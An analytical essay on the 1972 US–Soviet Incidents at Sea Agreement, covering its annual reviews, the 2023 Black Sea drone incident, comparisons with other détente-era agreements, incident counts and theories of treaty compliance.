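| 2016 | 8 June, Moscow |
| 2017 | 25 July, Newport, Rhode Island |
| 2018 | 25 July, Moscow |
| 2019 | 18 July, Washington |
| 2020 | None, because of the pandemic |
| 2021 | 25 May, Moscow |

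The dates from 2018 onwards come from three U.S. Navy announcements, *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018), *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019) and *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). The 2019 statement dates the 2018 meeting a day later than the 2018 statement does. In 2017 and 2018 the Americans said the talks dealt with Russian intercepts of American aircraft, while in 2019 and 2021 they referred to intercepts of "each other's aircraft". The later phrase is closer to the spirit of the reviews, though the change may only reflect a new press officer.

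Russian officials kept asking to update the agreement. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said in 2017 that there was room to refresh it, and in December 2020 that Moscow had given Washington "concrete ideas". *The US Navy is ready to discuss updating the agreement* (Kirsanov, 2021) reports that Admiral Michael Gilday, Richardson's successor, was open to discussing an update. The delegations met seven weeks after Gilday's remarks, but no revision followed.

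### A drone over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter intercepted an American drone in international airspace over the Black Sea. The Russians dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it before the fighter struck it, and the United States lost the drone. *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that these actions would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had had a crew.

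The 1972 text defines aircraft as "manned" craft, so a pilot who makes a mock attack on a patrol plane breaks the rules, but one who does the same to a drone doesn't, even if the drone is doing the same job in the same place. The negotiators had no reason to think about this, because nearly every military aircraft over the sea at the time had people in it.

Drones also weaken one of the motives for restraint. In the harassment game, each navy is more careful when the expected loss from an accident, r, is higher, and r is lower when a collision kills nobody. The Russian pilot still risked his life over the Black Sea, but if both aircraft had been drones, no pilot would have been at risk. But a government that has lost only a machine is under less pressure to retaliate. Scenario exercises described by CNAS similarly suggested that uncrewed craft might make a full-blown crisis more stable, even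 if agreed rules about them had broken down.

CNAS recommends amending the American agreements with China to cover uncrewed craft. The agreement with Russia would need a similar change. The two navies agreed on the 1973 protocol for merchant ships in less than a year, but more than three years after the loss of the drone, there is no sign that they have begun to discuss covering uncrewed craft.

### Where the agreement stands

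The last review that either navy appears to have announced was in May 2021. Neither seems to have announced that the reviews have stopped. Still, they are more likely to have lapsed, at least for a time, than to have continued in secret, it seems, because the Americans had publicised every recent meeting and would have been due to host in 2022, a few months after Russian troops advanced on Kyiv.

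The US Navy does not seem to have planned this. In March 2022, after the invasion, it was still telling crews to report violations in time for the next review. Other military contacts were poor but did not disappear. In May, Winkler noted that the American defence secretary had recently talked to his Russian counterpart for an hour. In February 2026 the two countries agreed to restore high-level military communication, which they had suspended in the autumn of 2021 (gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026)). The restored link connects the American commander in Europe with the head of the Russian General Staff. It could help in an emergency, but the two generals are unlikely to use it to review a year's complaints about flares and low passes.

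INCSEA is probably still in force. It would have renewed automatically in May 2023 and May 2026, and there is no report that either government gave notice to end it. Winkler thought in 2022 that the war could have justified withdrawal, but argued that the negotiators had designed the agreement for such times.

Russian officials still speak well of agreements of this type. In October 2026 the Russian embassy in Copenhagen complained that Denmark had refused to discuss one, the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* reported in *Дания отказалась от предложения РФ по предотвращению инцидентов на море* (Карташов, 2026). A Danish military helicopter had come within 10 metres of a Russian warship in June, and in September a Russian corvette had fired two red flares towards another Danish helicopter. The embassy said that Russia had long had such agreements in force with many NATO countries.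 It was trying to make Denmark look unreasonable, and it did not say whether the American agreement was among them or when Russian officers had last met with any of those countries to review one.

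## Narrow and broad agreements of the same period compared

INCSEA was a minor item at the summit where Warner and Gorshkov signed it. The joint communiqué, sent to the UN Security Council with the other summit documents (Malik and Bush 1972, *Letter Dated 2 June 1972 from the Permanent Representatives*), dealt with INCSEA in two sentences, under a heading it shared with talks on merchant shipping. Nixon and Brezhnev gave far more prominence to the Basic Principles of Relations, a twelve-point statement of how the two superpowers would treat each other. Because the same leaders approved broad and narrow agreements in the same week, we can compare how the agreements fared without allowing for a different political climate at the start.

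### One week in Moscow

The Basic Principles were very broad. The two leaders promised to do their utmost to avoid military confrontations, to show restraint, and not to seek "unilateral advantage" at each other's expense. They also promised to encourage trade, tourism and cultural exchange, and to set up joint commissions where feasible, but they created none to apply the principles themselves.

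The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty was narrower but required more of each side. It limited defences against long-range missiles, on the reasoning that a country with strong defences might be tempted to strike first, hoping to stop the weakened retaliation. Each side could defend two sites, which a 1974 protocol reduced to one. According to the Wilson Center, the negotiations on this treaty and a companion limit on missile numbers took two and a half years and could have failed right up to the end.

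Four agreements on science and technology, space, health and the environment required much less. Medical researchers would start with cancer, heart disease and environmental health, and the two space programmes would try to dock two crewed spacecraft in 1975. The spacecraft docked that July, and the crews visited each other's craft as planned.

At their next summit, in June 1973, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War. Its preamble builds on the Basic Principles (FAS, 1973). Moscow had first proposed that the two countries promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other. That would have alarmed America's European allies, who relied on American nuclear weapons to deter a larger Soviet army. Kissinger spent a year turning the proposal into a general promise to avoid nuclear war and to consult urgently if one threatened.

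The table covers these agreements through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 and the declaration of martial law in Poland two years later.

| Agreement | Scope | Machinery | After Afghanistan and Poland | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCSEA | Ships and aircraft near each other | Annual navy review | Reviews went on with less hospitality | Probably still in force |
| Basic Principles | The whole relationship | None of its own | Already discredited | No formal end |
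| Prevention of Nuclear War | Any risk of nuclear war | A promise to consult | Little practical role | No formal end |
| ABM Treaty | Missile defences | Standing joint commission | Commission kept meeting | US withdrew in June 2002 |
| Science and technology | Joint research | Joint commission | US cut contacts, then refused to renew | Lapsed in July 1982 |
| Space | Joint missions and research | Joint working groups | US refused to renew | Lapsed in May 1982; new agreement in 1987 |
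| Health | Medical research | Joint committee | US cut contacts but let it renew | US–Russian successor in 1994 |
| Environment | Joint research and protection | Joint committee | US cut contacts but let it renew | US–Russian successor in 1994 |

These agreements have very different records, and their breadth explains only some of the difference. People who look to détente for ideas today tend to group them together. ChinaFile's *U.S.-Soviet Détente and the Future of U.S.-China Relations*, for example, presents them as parts of one history that the United States and China might learn from.

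The space agreement was narrow and technical, and it had produced the widely admired Apollo–Soyuz mission. The United States still let it lapse, partly because of how it was renewed. The space and science agreements ran for five years and could continue only if both governments agreed, so Reagan could punish Moscow over Poland by not renewing them. The health and environment agreements renewed automatically unless one side gave notice, as INCSEA does, and they stayed in force even though American officials cancelled many of the meetings.

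Governments also find it easy to give up cooperation that they will hardly miss. In a 1976 letter to the Congressional Research Service (1977), a member of the University of Washington's Institute for Marine Studies assessed a similar US–Soviet agreement on ocean research. Such agreements came with détente and had symbolic value, the member wrote, but scientists from the two countries would have found ways to work together anyway. That makes the ocean agreement shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. A shallow agreement is easy to keep, but also convenient to cancel when a president wants to show displeasure.

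The ABM Treaty was harder to keep than the narrow agreements, and it lasted thirty years. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay a new treaty on long-range weapons but did not withdraw from the ABM Treaty. The treaty also survived a serious violation, a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which American satellites found in 1983 and the Soviet foreign minister admitted to in 1989. Its survival is evidence against the common view that only undemanding pacts last. The evidence is weaker because no one knows how many defences the two countries would have built without the treaty. The United States finished only one site, and closed it in 1976.

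By late 2001, according to the National Security Archive, a research group, the George W. Bush administration was determined to change the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty so that it could build a national missile defence. Bush gave notice of withdrawal that December. This is roughly what Rawls expected of a modus vivendi, since the United States had become much stronger than Russia and no longer saw enough benefit in the bargain. The same shift in power affected INCSEA, but that agreement did not stop the United States from doing anything it badly wanted to do.

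These are only eight cases, and the governments did not choose each agreement's design at random. INCSEA may have lasted because collisions at sea are an easy subject, and it might have lasted under different rules. The cases also affected each other. The summit gave the two navies a deadline and a friendly occasion for signing, and it probably would not have happened without the larger agreements. The comparison can disprove a general rule, because one exception is enough. The space agreement, for example, disproves the idea that technical cooperation is safe from political quarrels. But the table cannot be used to estimate the odds that another narrow pact would last.

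### Two readings of equality and restraint

According to American Foreign Relations' reference work *Superpower Diplomacy*, the Soviet Union drafted the Basic Principles and the United States accepted them without significant changes. The work describes the document as grand language covering up real conflicts of interest. Nixon's government does not seem to have expected the text to bind it closely. On 16 May 1972, Kissinger assured the Chinese ambassador to the UN that Washington would agree to nothing in Moscow that hurt China, according to a record in the U.S. State Department's *Documents on China, 1969–1972*, which has a draft of the principles attached.

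*Managing U.S.-Soviet Rivalry* (George, 1983), edited by the Stanford political scientist Alexander George, is the most thorough study of what went wrong. It traces how the text came to be ambiguous about what each side had to do to prevent a crisis. For example, Soviet leaders took "equality" to mean that the United States had accepted them as a power of the same rank, with the same right to a say in places like the Middle East, while American officials had in mind something closer to equal security. The Americans also took "restraint" to mean that Moscow would stop exploiting other countries' wars.

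The Soviets did not hide their reading. Georgi Arbatov, the director of the Soviet institute that studied the United States, published his in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal nine months after the summit. Arbatov (1973), in *On Soviet-American Relations*, welcomed the promise of equality as the end of America's belief in military superiority. In the same article he wrote that relations with the United States would, "in the historical sense", remain "relations of struggle". He quoted Brezhnev's hope of moving that struggle into a channel that did not threaten war. This is close to what Etzioni meant by a self-encapsulating conflict, and on this view a government could sign the Basic Principles in good faith and go on arming revolutionaries in Africa. (Arbatov's list of the summit's achievements leaves out INCSEA.)

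The two agreements were first tested in October 1973. Soviet leaders had some warning that Egypt and Syria were about to attack Israel, and many Americans thought the agreements obliged them to share it. But in June, the day after signing the agreement on nuclear war, Brezhnev had spent hours warning Nixon that the Middle East would explode without a settlement. Moscow also complained that Washington was shutting it out of the peace negotiations, which seemed inconsistent with equality. Each side could therefore quote the text against the other. Nixon and Kissinger played down the Soviet failure to give a clearer warning in order to protect détente at home, and the two governments never met afterwards to agree on what the principles had required.

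The two sides kept using the language about equality and unilateral advantage without defining it. The United Nations' *Basic Principles of Negotiations on the Further Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1974), guidelines for arms talks that the two leaders signed in June 1973, repeats it. Soviet and Cuban intervention in Angola and then Ethiopia made the disagreement worse. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Style Detente* treats Carter's speech at Annapolis in June 1978 as a protest against the Soviet idea of détente. Six years after Nixon had signed what appeared to be shared rules, Carter warned in that speech that competition "without shared rules" would lead to graver tensions.

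High expectations for détente made the disappointment worse. According to *Soviet Overreach, 1973–1979*, a history of Soviet policy, the prospects for partnership looked better at the end of 1972 than at any time since 1945, but by 1975 American politicians of both parties were attacking détente and the word had become tainted. The Incidents at Sea Agreement had raised no such hopes among the public, most of whom had never heard of it.

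INCSEA's "well clear" is about as vague as "restraint", so vague wording cannot be the whole explanation. The difference is that the navies met every year to go through particular cases, such as a low pass on a known date, and gradually worked out what the words meant in practice. George (1986), in *US-Soviet Global Rivalry*, recommended something similar for the superpowers' wider competition. He concluded that general principles and codes of conduct were not workable, and proposed that the two governments discuss each region separately and compare how much each had at stake there. If one government cared much more about a region, the other had a reason to hold back.

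George did not expect this to work every time, because governments often don't know how much they care about a place until a crisis begins there, and they may fail to tell their rival in time. INCSEA's method is also hard to apply to high politics. Governments could blame an incident at sea on a young officer's bad seamanship, but Brezhnev could not have explained an airlift to Angola that way.

### Did INCSEA widen?

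INCSEA is cited as a narrow agreement that stayed narrow, and its text has hardly changed since the 1973 protocol. But related agreements followed, and whether they count as widening depends on what widening means. It could mean that other countries copy the agreement for their own navies, that the same two governments apply its methods to other military dangers, or that their political systems converge.

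Other countries copied the Incidents at Sea Agreement. In a 1996 paper for the Naval History and Heritage Command, Winkler listed eleven that had similar accords with Russia, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, as well as an accord between Germany and Poland. Britain signed first, in July 1986, fourteen years after the American agreement, and most of the others followed between 1988 and 1994. The delay suggests that the American example alone was not enough to persuade them. They signed when relations with Moscow were improving for other reasons.

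In December 1994 Israel and a group of Arab states agreed on the text of a Middle Eastern version of INCSEA. It never took effect because it was part of wider talks on regional arms control, which broke down the following year over Israel's nuclear weapons. INCSEA had avoided this danger because the US and Soviet navies negotiated it separately and neither government made it wait for a settlement of anything else.

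The best example of growth within the military field is the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, which the heads of the two armed forces, Admiral William Crowe and General Mikhail Moiseyev, signed in Moscow on 12 June 1989. It covers four things:

- troops, ships or aircraft that enter the other country by accident or in distress;
- lasers that could injure people or damage equipment;
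- activity in areas that the two sides have marked for special caution;
- interference with the networks through which commanders control their forces.

The agreement applied to all the armed forces, not only to encounters at sea. It used INCSEA's method of agreed signals, radio procedures and a joint commission of officers that met to discuss compliance. The first rule would have covered a flight like the one that took two American generals to Soviet Armenia by mistake in 1970, and the laser rule filled a gap in the 1972 text.

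The statement on innocent passage followed on 23 September 1989. The collisions off Crimea the year before had shown that the two governments disagreed about the law. They declared that all ships, including warships, may pass through territorial waters without asking permission or giving notice, whatever their weapons or means of propulsion. A coastal state that doubts whether a passage is innocent should first tell the ship why and give it a chance to explain or correct its conduct. The two governments settled the dispute by agreeing on the law, without setting up any new mechanism.

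The Soviet Union wanted to go much further. *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building* (Lacy 1991), a RAND study for the Pentagon, reviews the naval proposals that Moscow had made since 1986. They included advance notice of naval exercises, observers on board, zones closed to anti-submarine forces and a ban on exercises in busy straits. In March 1989 the Soviets also proposed a version of INCSEA for all the states around Europe's seas. The United States rejected nearly all of these proposals.

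The United States was at least as responsible as the Soviet Union for keeping INCSEA narrow in the late 1980s, and some of its reasons were sound. America lies between two oceans and depends on its navy to reach its allies, so rules restricting fleets would have constrained it more than the Soviet Union, which was mostly a land power. But Lacy also thought that even harmless exchanges of information could lead to demands the US Navy could not accept. This fear of spillover made the Americans less willing to take small steps.

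Lacy noted that the United States could instead restrain its navy voluntarily, without the complications of a treaty. President Bush took a step of this kind in September 1991, when he announced that American warships would stop carrying short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev soon matched him. This was a larger change than anything in INCSEA, whose procedures played no visible part in it.

Evidence of convergence is much weaker. Naval visits between the two countries seem to have followed changes in political relations. American and Soviet warships exchanged visits to Leningrad and Boston in 1975, during détente, but the exchanges then stopped for fourteen years while INCSEA stayed in force. In July 1989 three Soviet ships visited Norfolk, Virginia. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum suggests that the easing of tension under INCSEA ultimately led to this visit, and the agreement may have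 helped, since the two navies already knew how to deal with each other.

### The best case for spillover

There is stronger evidence than INCSEA that cooperation spreads. The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that arms control began as a shared understanding among experts. In the late 1950s, American strategists and scientists, including Schelling, worked out why rivals might gain from limiting their own weapons. Some of them joined or advised the Kennedy administration, and they explained their ideas to Soviet scientists at private conferences. Adler traces the influence of these ideas as far as the ABM Treaty.

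In June 1967, two weeks after the Six-Day War, McNamara told Kosygin that missile defences would drive the arms race. Kosygin was indignant, because he thought that defending one's people was plainly moral and that offensive weapons were the problem. Five years later his government signed a treaty based on McNamara's argument. The same men were in power and the Soviet system was no freer, so political reform cannot explain the change. Soviet leaders may have feared that the United States would win a race to build defences because of its technology. Even so, they probably could not have negotiated the treaty without experts on both sides who understood its logic. Neofunctionalists would recognise this kind of learning, even though no common market drove it.

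Military exercises on land provide a second piece of evidence. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 governments promised to announce large manoeuvres in Europe, so that an exercise would not look like preparation for an attack. The rules were weak, and the same governments replaced them with much stronger ones at Stockholm in September 1986.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of exercises | 21 days, above 25,000 troops | 42 days, above 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
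| Soviet territory covered | A strip 250 km wide near the border | Everything west of the Urals |
| Foreign observers | Optional | Required above 17,000 troops |
| Inspection on request | None | Yes, with no right of refusal |

The Soviet Union had treated inspection as spying for decades. In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet military exercise near Minsk, and that December the two superpowers signed a treaty that abolished their intermediate-range missiles and required far more intrusive inspections. In this case a small confidence-building measure did lead, step by step, to deep cuts in weapons. Officials from the hostile blocs had spent ten years learning to write rules that both could follow.

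### What changed in Moscow

The obvious reply is that the leap came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. The Stockholm conference had opened in January 1984 and stalled over inspection. In August 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet General Staff, came to Stockholm to announce that Moscow would accept it. The forum and most of the arguments were the same, but the Soviet leader had changed. Gorbachev had domestic reasons for wanting an agreement, above all an economy that could no longer sustain the arms race. The agreements of 1989 and most of the copies of INCSEA also date from his time in power or just after it.

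Some of the growth came earlier, however. Brezhnev said in 1981 that he would accept measures covering all of the European Soviet Union if the West made a similar concession. In September 1983, days after the destruction of the Korean airliner, the 35 governments agreed to hold the Stockholm conference and to seek binding, verifiable measures. The old Soviet leadership was therefore willing to widen the scope of the rules, but the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors only under a new leadership.

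Experts may also have shaped what the new leadership wanted. In the early 1980s Arbatov, who had written of endless struggle in 1973, sat on an international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme, which argued that neither bloc could make itself safe at the other's expense. Arbatov later advised Gorbachev, who adopted much the same idea. Ten years of contact could therefore have given a reformer better ideas without helping one reach power, and if Gorbachev's rivals had won in 1985, those ideas might not have become policy.

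The Helsinki case is also weaker evidence for narrow pacts than it first appears. The rules on manoeuvres were a small part of the Final Act, which also dealt with borders, trade and human rights. Dissidents in Moscow, Prague and Warsaw formed groups to hold their governments to its human rights clauses, and historians who credit Helsinki with political change in the Soviet bloc usually point to those groups. A negotiator who wanted a narrow pact would have left out the clauses that gave those groups their opportunity.

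## What incident counts and treaty statistics show

The history of a few agreements can suggest why one lasted and another didn't, but it is a poor guide to how much difference any of them made. For INCSEA, people have tried to count collisions and mock attacks, and almost all agree that there were fewer after 1972. Political scientists have also compared larger numbers of treaties, and some doubt that a good record of compliance means much.

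### Counting incidents

INCSEA owes some of its reputation to Sean Lynn-Jones, who called it "a quiet success for arms control" in the title of a 1985 article. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) gives the best supporting figure: two years after the agreement took effect, incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40. Pedrozo, a retired US Navy lawyer, took the figure from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired rear admiral. It is unclear which year had 100 incidents or what counted as an incident, and neither navy seems to have published yearly counts that would settle the matter.

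Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea* lists some 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972 and more than 300 reportable incidents since then, according to Bogart's *Book Review*. The book's coverage ends in 2016, so the averages are about nine a year before the agreement and seven a year after it. But the earlier list includes aircraft and ships of the Soviet Union's allies, and the later one adds encounters with the Chinese navy. The book's totals are also hard to reconcile with Pedrozo's. If the two navies had 100 incidents a year in the late 1960s, three such years would have produced more than Winkler lists for all of 1945 to 1972.

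A broader definition gives a far larger number. War on the Rocks' *Crowded Skies and Turbulent Seas* counts about 2,900 incidents between NATO and Russian forces from 2013 to 2020. Roughly 85% of them were aircraft intercepting other aircraft, which is often routine and does not necessarily break INCSEA's rules. Without the intercepts, the total falls to about 435.

| Count | Period | What it covers | Average per year |
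|---|---|---|---|
| Pedrozo | Before INCSEA | US–Soviet incidents | 100 |
| Pedrozo | Two years after | US–Soviet incidents | 40 |
| Bogart, from Winkler's book | 1945–1972 | Hostile encounters with Soviet and allied forces | About 9 |
| Bogart, from Winkler's book | 1972–2016 | Reportable incidents with Soviet, Russian and Chinese forces | About 7 |
| War on the Rocks | 2013–2020 | NATO–Russian incidents, mostly air intercepts | About 360 |

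These figures cannot be combined into a single trend, because a change of definition affects them more than the agreement plausibly could. Only Pedrozo's two figures appear to be comparable with each other.

Officials and historians have also given general impressions. According to FAS, US navy secretary Lehman said in 1983 that this part of Soviet-American relations was "getting better rather than worse". Two years later he called incidents "way down". He had an interest in praising the agreement because his own navy ran it. But he was also asking Congress to pay for a fleet of almost 600 ships, which gave him a reason to make the Soviet navy sound dangerous. That makes his praise a little more credible.

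Winkler writes that incidents dropped substantially in the agreement's first decade. McKinney (2019), in a review of *Incidents at Sea*, accepts that both their number and their severity fell, but complains that Winkler used virtually no Russian sources. This affects the counts as well as the narrative, because American records mostly cover what the Soviets did to Americans and may omit the low passes by American jets that so annoyed Gorshkov. Soviet records might show a smaller or larger improvement.

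### Other explanations for the fall

Even if Pedrozo's figures are right, fewer incidents don't necessarily mean that encounters became safer, because the ships may have met less often. The table below uses Pedrozo's incident counts and invented numbers of encounters.

| | Encounters | Incidents | Incidents per 100 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agreement | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| After, if the navies met less often | 400 | 40 | 10 |
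| After, if they met as often as before | 1,000 | 40 | 4 |

In the second row, incidents have fallen by 60%, but each meeting with a Soviet ship is as dangerous as before. In the third row, each meeting has become much safer. Telling these cases apart would require knowing how often the two navies met, and nobody seems to have published that.

The number of encounters between the two navies may have changed. The US Navy shrank from more than 900 ships in 1968 to fewer than 600 in 1975, and the end of the American war in Vietnam took many ships away from a coast where Soviet vessels had watched them. But the Soviet navy was spending more time far from home. *Cold War at sea* describes several benign years after 1972, followed by changes in American policy and strategy that brought the two fleets together more often. The rise in incidents in the 1980s is therefore as ambiguous as the earlier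 fall. For example, if encounters had risen from 400 to 1,000 and incidents from 40 to 60, the number of incidents per encounter would have fallen from 10% to 6% even though the total rose.

The 1973 Arab–Israeli war provides the best evidence that incidents did not fall only because the two navies met less often. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean, and both contact and political tension were about as intense as they ever became. Pedrozo reports that no serious incidents occurred between the ships and partly credits INCSEA. Still, this is one episode, both governments were watching their fleets closely, and crews can break many rules without causing a serious incident.

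Détente could also explain the drop in incidents, and its effect is hard to separate from the agreement's because both began at about the same time. If better relations had been the whole cause, incidents should have returned to their old level once relations collapsed after the invasion of Afghanistan. They did rise, but Lehman's remark in 1985 implies that they stayed well below the level of the 1960s. This is some evidence that the agreement itself reduced incidents, though it depends on the word of one official who gave no figures.

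Redden and Saunders found a lull in incidents in 1968 and 1969, before INCSEA was signed, which makes it hard to credit the agreement with the entire fall. Governments also tend to negotiate after a bad spell, and incidents usually return to a more ordinary level afterwards whatever governments sign. A fair comparison would measure the years after 1972 against the average for the previous five or six years, including the quiet ones, rather than against the worst years.

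INCSEA also changed what the navies recorded. Before 1972, a captain had little reason to write up minor harassment. Afterwards, his superiors wanted evidence for the annual review. If crews had reported half of 100 incidents before the agreement and all of 50 incidents after it, the official count would have stayed at 50 while the real number halved. Fuller reporting would therefore hide some of the improvement. But reporting can also decline. In 2022, the US Navy had to remind its crews to send in their complaints.

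The agreement probably caused part of the fall. All the testimony supports this, what happened at sea during the 1973 war is hard to explain by a lack of contact, and some of the gains seem to have lasted beyond détente. But the agreement should not be credited with a precise figure such as 60%.

### Yuan Zhang's objection

Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, has questioned the agreement's reputation on different grounds. According to the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?*, Zhang used American government records of the negotiations to argue that each side cared more about reducing incidents in a way that suited its other strategic and tactical aims than about escaping a shared danger. Zhang concluded that the agreement did not ease tension between the two countries and "merely changed the form of confrontation".

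The records support much of this. The United States rejected fixed distances partly to protect its spying, and it kept submarines out of the agreement. The claim about Soviet motives has weaker support, because American records are indirect evidence of what Moscow wanted.

The conclusion is a serious criticism of INCSEA if one expected the agreement to bring the two countries closer. But the rivals Etzioni describes agree to change the form of their confrontation, and some forms kill fewer people than others. Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, considers the agreement's decision to leave political disputes alone one of its main strengths. In Griffiths's view, the agreement let the two navies manage a confrontation together, even one their governments had ordered. When Soviet ships rammed two American ones off Crimea in 1988, the captains could talk to each other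 as it happened, and both sides understood the message.

Zhang's argument would be stronger if the two navies had moved their dangerous behaviour to places the agreement didn't cover. The collisions off Crimea did fall outside its rules, and American and Russian submarines collided in the Barents Sea in 1992 and 1993. But submarines had followed each other long before 1972, and there is no sign that either navy sent more of them because the agreement restrained its surface ships. The evidence so far suggests that INCSEA left some existing dangers in place, not that it created new ones.

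### Easy music

By the early 1990s several scholars had noticed that governments keep most of the treaties they sign, even though nobody punishes them for breaking one. Abram and Antonia Chayes, American lawyers who had both served in government, explained this by arguing that governments seldom break a treaty on purpose. More often, they said, the wording is unclear, the government lacks the means to do what it promised, or economic and social conditions have changed. They concluded that the parties should treat a breach as a problem to solve together, through consultation, technical help and more openness, and should be wary of retaliation, which can set off a long exchange of reprisals.

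INCSEA's annual review, with its discussion of complaints and its lack of penalties, could have come from their book.

Downs and colleagues replied in 1996 that a high rate of compliance may only show that governments choose treaties they will find easy to keep. They gave the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either place and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that her own orchestras have switched to easier pieces.

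Their theoretical argument uses a model of two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff if they had no treaty. A deeper cut benefits both, but it also increases what either could gain by cheating. In their example, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if each country expects two periods of retaliation for cheating. Even if retaliation lasted for ever, the deepest cut the two could sustain would be about 37%. (The harassment game works in a similar way, with a ban on harassment in place of a tariff cut.)

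Downs and colleagues examined the arms agreements that the United States had made since 1945 and asked how far each one departed from what the parties were already doing. The 1972 limit on missile numbers froze land-based launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish the ones it had started. The second treaty on long-range weapons, from 1979, would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. The agreements from the end of the Cold War went much further, and one of them cut warheads by about 40%. But Downs and colleagues doubt that these later agreements were as deep as they look, because the Soviet government whose plans would serve as the baseline was disappearing. They point out that one would not measure NATO's influence on Germany by comparing the country's behaviour in wartime with its behaviour afterwards.

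More demanding agreements had more trouble. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set real limits on warships, and several signatories exceeded them. Two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than Japan had announced. In trade, members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) authorised retaliation only once. When they agreed to much deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also made retaliation close to automatic.

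The Chayeses gave a reasonable answer in their 1995 book, *The New Sovereignty*. They argued that a modern state needs to remain in good standing in many international bodies, so its government has reasons to keep even an inconvenient promise. The case for enforcement also assumes that governments are usually tempted to cheat. If many treaties instead deal with problems of coordination, such as which side of a channel ships should use, there is little to enforce. Downs and colleagues, who argue for enforcement, admit that they cannot observe how common each kind of problem is. Their sample is a list of American agreements that they judged case by case, so it works better as an illustration of their argument than as proof.

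INCSEA does not settle the dispute, because it had both mechanisms. The navies met once a year to discuss their problems, and between meetings each could harass the other if it felt cheated.

### Who signs, and what they sign

Jana von Stein tested a related worry with statistics in 2005. Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept Article VIII of its charter, a rule against restricting payments for ordinary trade. Earlier research had found that governments that accepted the rule imposed fewer restrictions than those that had not. Von Stein used a method designed to account for whatever had led governments to accept it, including motives that do not appear in the data, and found that acceptance had little effect of its own. The IMF had generally encouraged governments to accept the rule only when they were ready to obey it.

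In a hypothetical case, 80% of signatories avoid restrictions, compared with 40% of other countries. Comparing the two groups would put the treaty's effect at 40 percentage points, but if 70% of the signatories would have avoided restrictions anyway, the actual effect is 10 points. Defenders of the earlier finding answered that a treaty can attract countries already willing to comply and still constrain them later, and they disputed von Stein's statistical assumptions.

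INCSEA fits the same pattern. The Soviet navy signed when it had young captains it didn't trust and spy ships of its own to protect. Most of the countries that copied the agreement did so when relations with Moscow were already improving. Some of the good behaviour that followed would have happened without an agreement.

Barbara Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2016) examines how governments design agreements, using a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations' treaty collection. The random sample is valuable because most other work, including the comparison of détente agreements, starts with treaties that somebody already found interesting. Koremenos found that only about half of the agreements have formal procedures for settling disputes, and that governments tend to include them where cooperation is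 difficult. Governments also prefer agreements of limited duration when they are unsure how the benefits will turn out. INCSEA's three-year terms fit this finding well, since neither navy knew in 1972 which of them the rules would favour.

In earlier work with Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal, published in 2001, she argued that governments widen the scope of an agreement when they need to make trades, so that a country that loses on one subject can gain on another. This offers a reason other than hostility for INCSEA's narrow scope, because two navies that both want fewer collisions have less need for such trades. The Americans and Soviets could settle most of the text without bringing in grain sales or Berlin, and they dropped or postponed the points on which one side would have lost.

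### Why limits on weapons are rarer

INCSEA set no limits on weapons. Governments seldom agree to such limits, although the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspectors may learn too much. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, which they think is incomplete because a government can always let inspectors in.

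Suppose a country would gain 3 from arming in secret and lose 10 if its rival caught it. It will keep a promise not to arm only if the chance of being caught is at least 30%. If the rival would catch it only 20% of the time using satellites, the two countries need inspections. But inspectors who visit an air base to look for forbidden missiles also learn where the fuel is and how many planes can fly. If that information would help the rival win a war, the country will refuse inspections, and there will be no agreement even though both sides would have preferred one. Coe and Vaynman call this a trade-off between transparency and security.

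They develop the idea in a mathematical model and test it against three histories, which together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even when it had nothing to hide, because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its weaknesses. The powers had most success in limiting large warships, which spies could check without permission. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own. Three cases are a small sample, however much arming they account for, and the authors chose them.

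The trade-off hardly arises for most of INCSEA. When a destroyer aims its guns at another ship, that ship's crew can detect the violation from what they would see anyway. Submarines are the exception, but the agreement leaves them out. The agreement may have lasted partly because its rules were easy to check, whether or not they were easy to keep.

### How much did INCSEA demand?

INCSEA's depth depends on how many incidents there would have been without it. Pedrozo's figure is 40 a year after the signing. If the old rate of 100 a year would otherwise have continued, INCSEA prevented 60 incidents a year. If détente and smaller fleets would have reduced the rate to 70 anyway, it prevented 30, and if they would have reduced it to 40, it prevented none.

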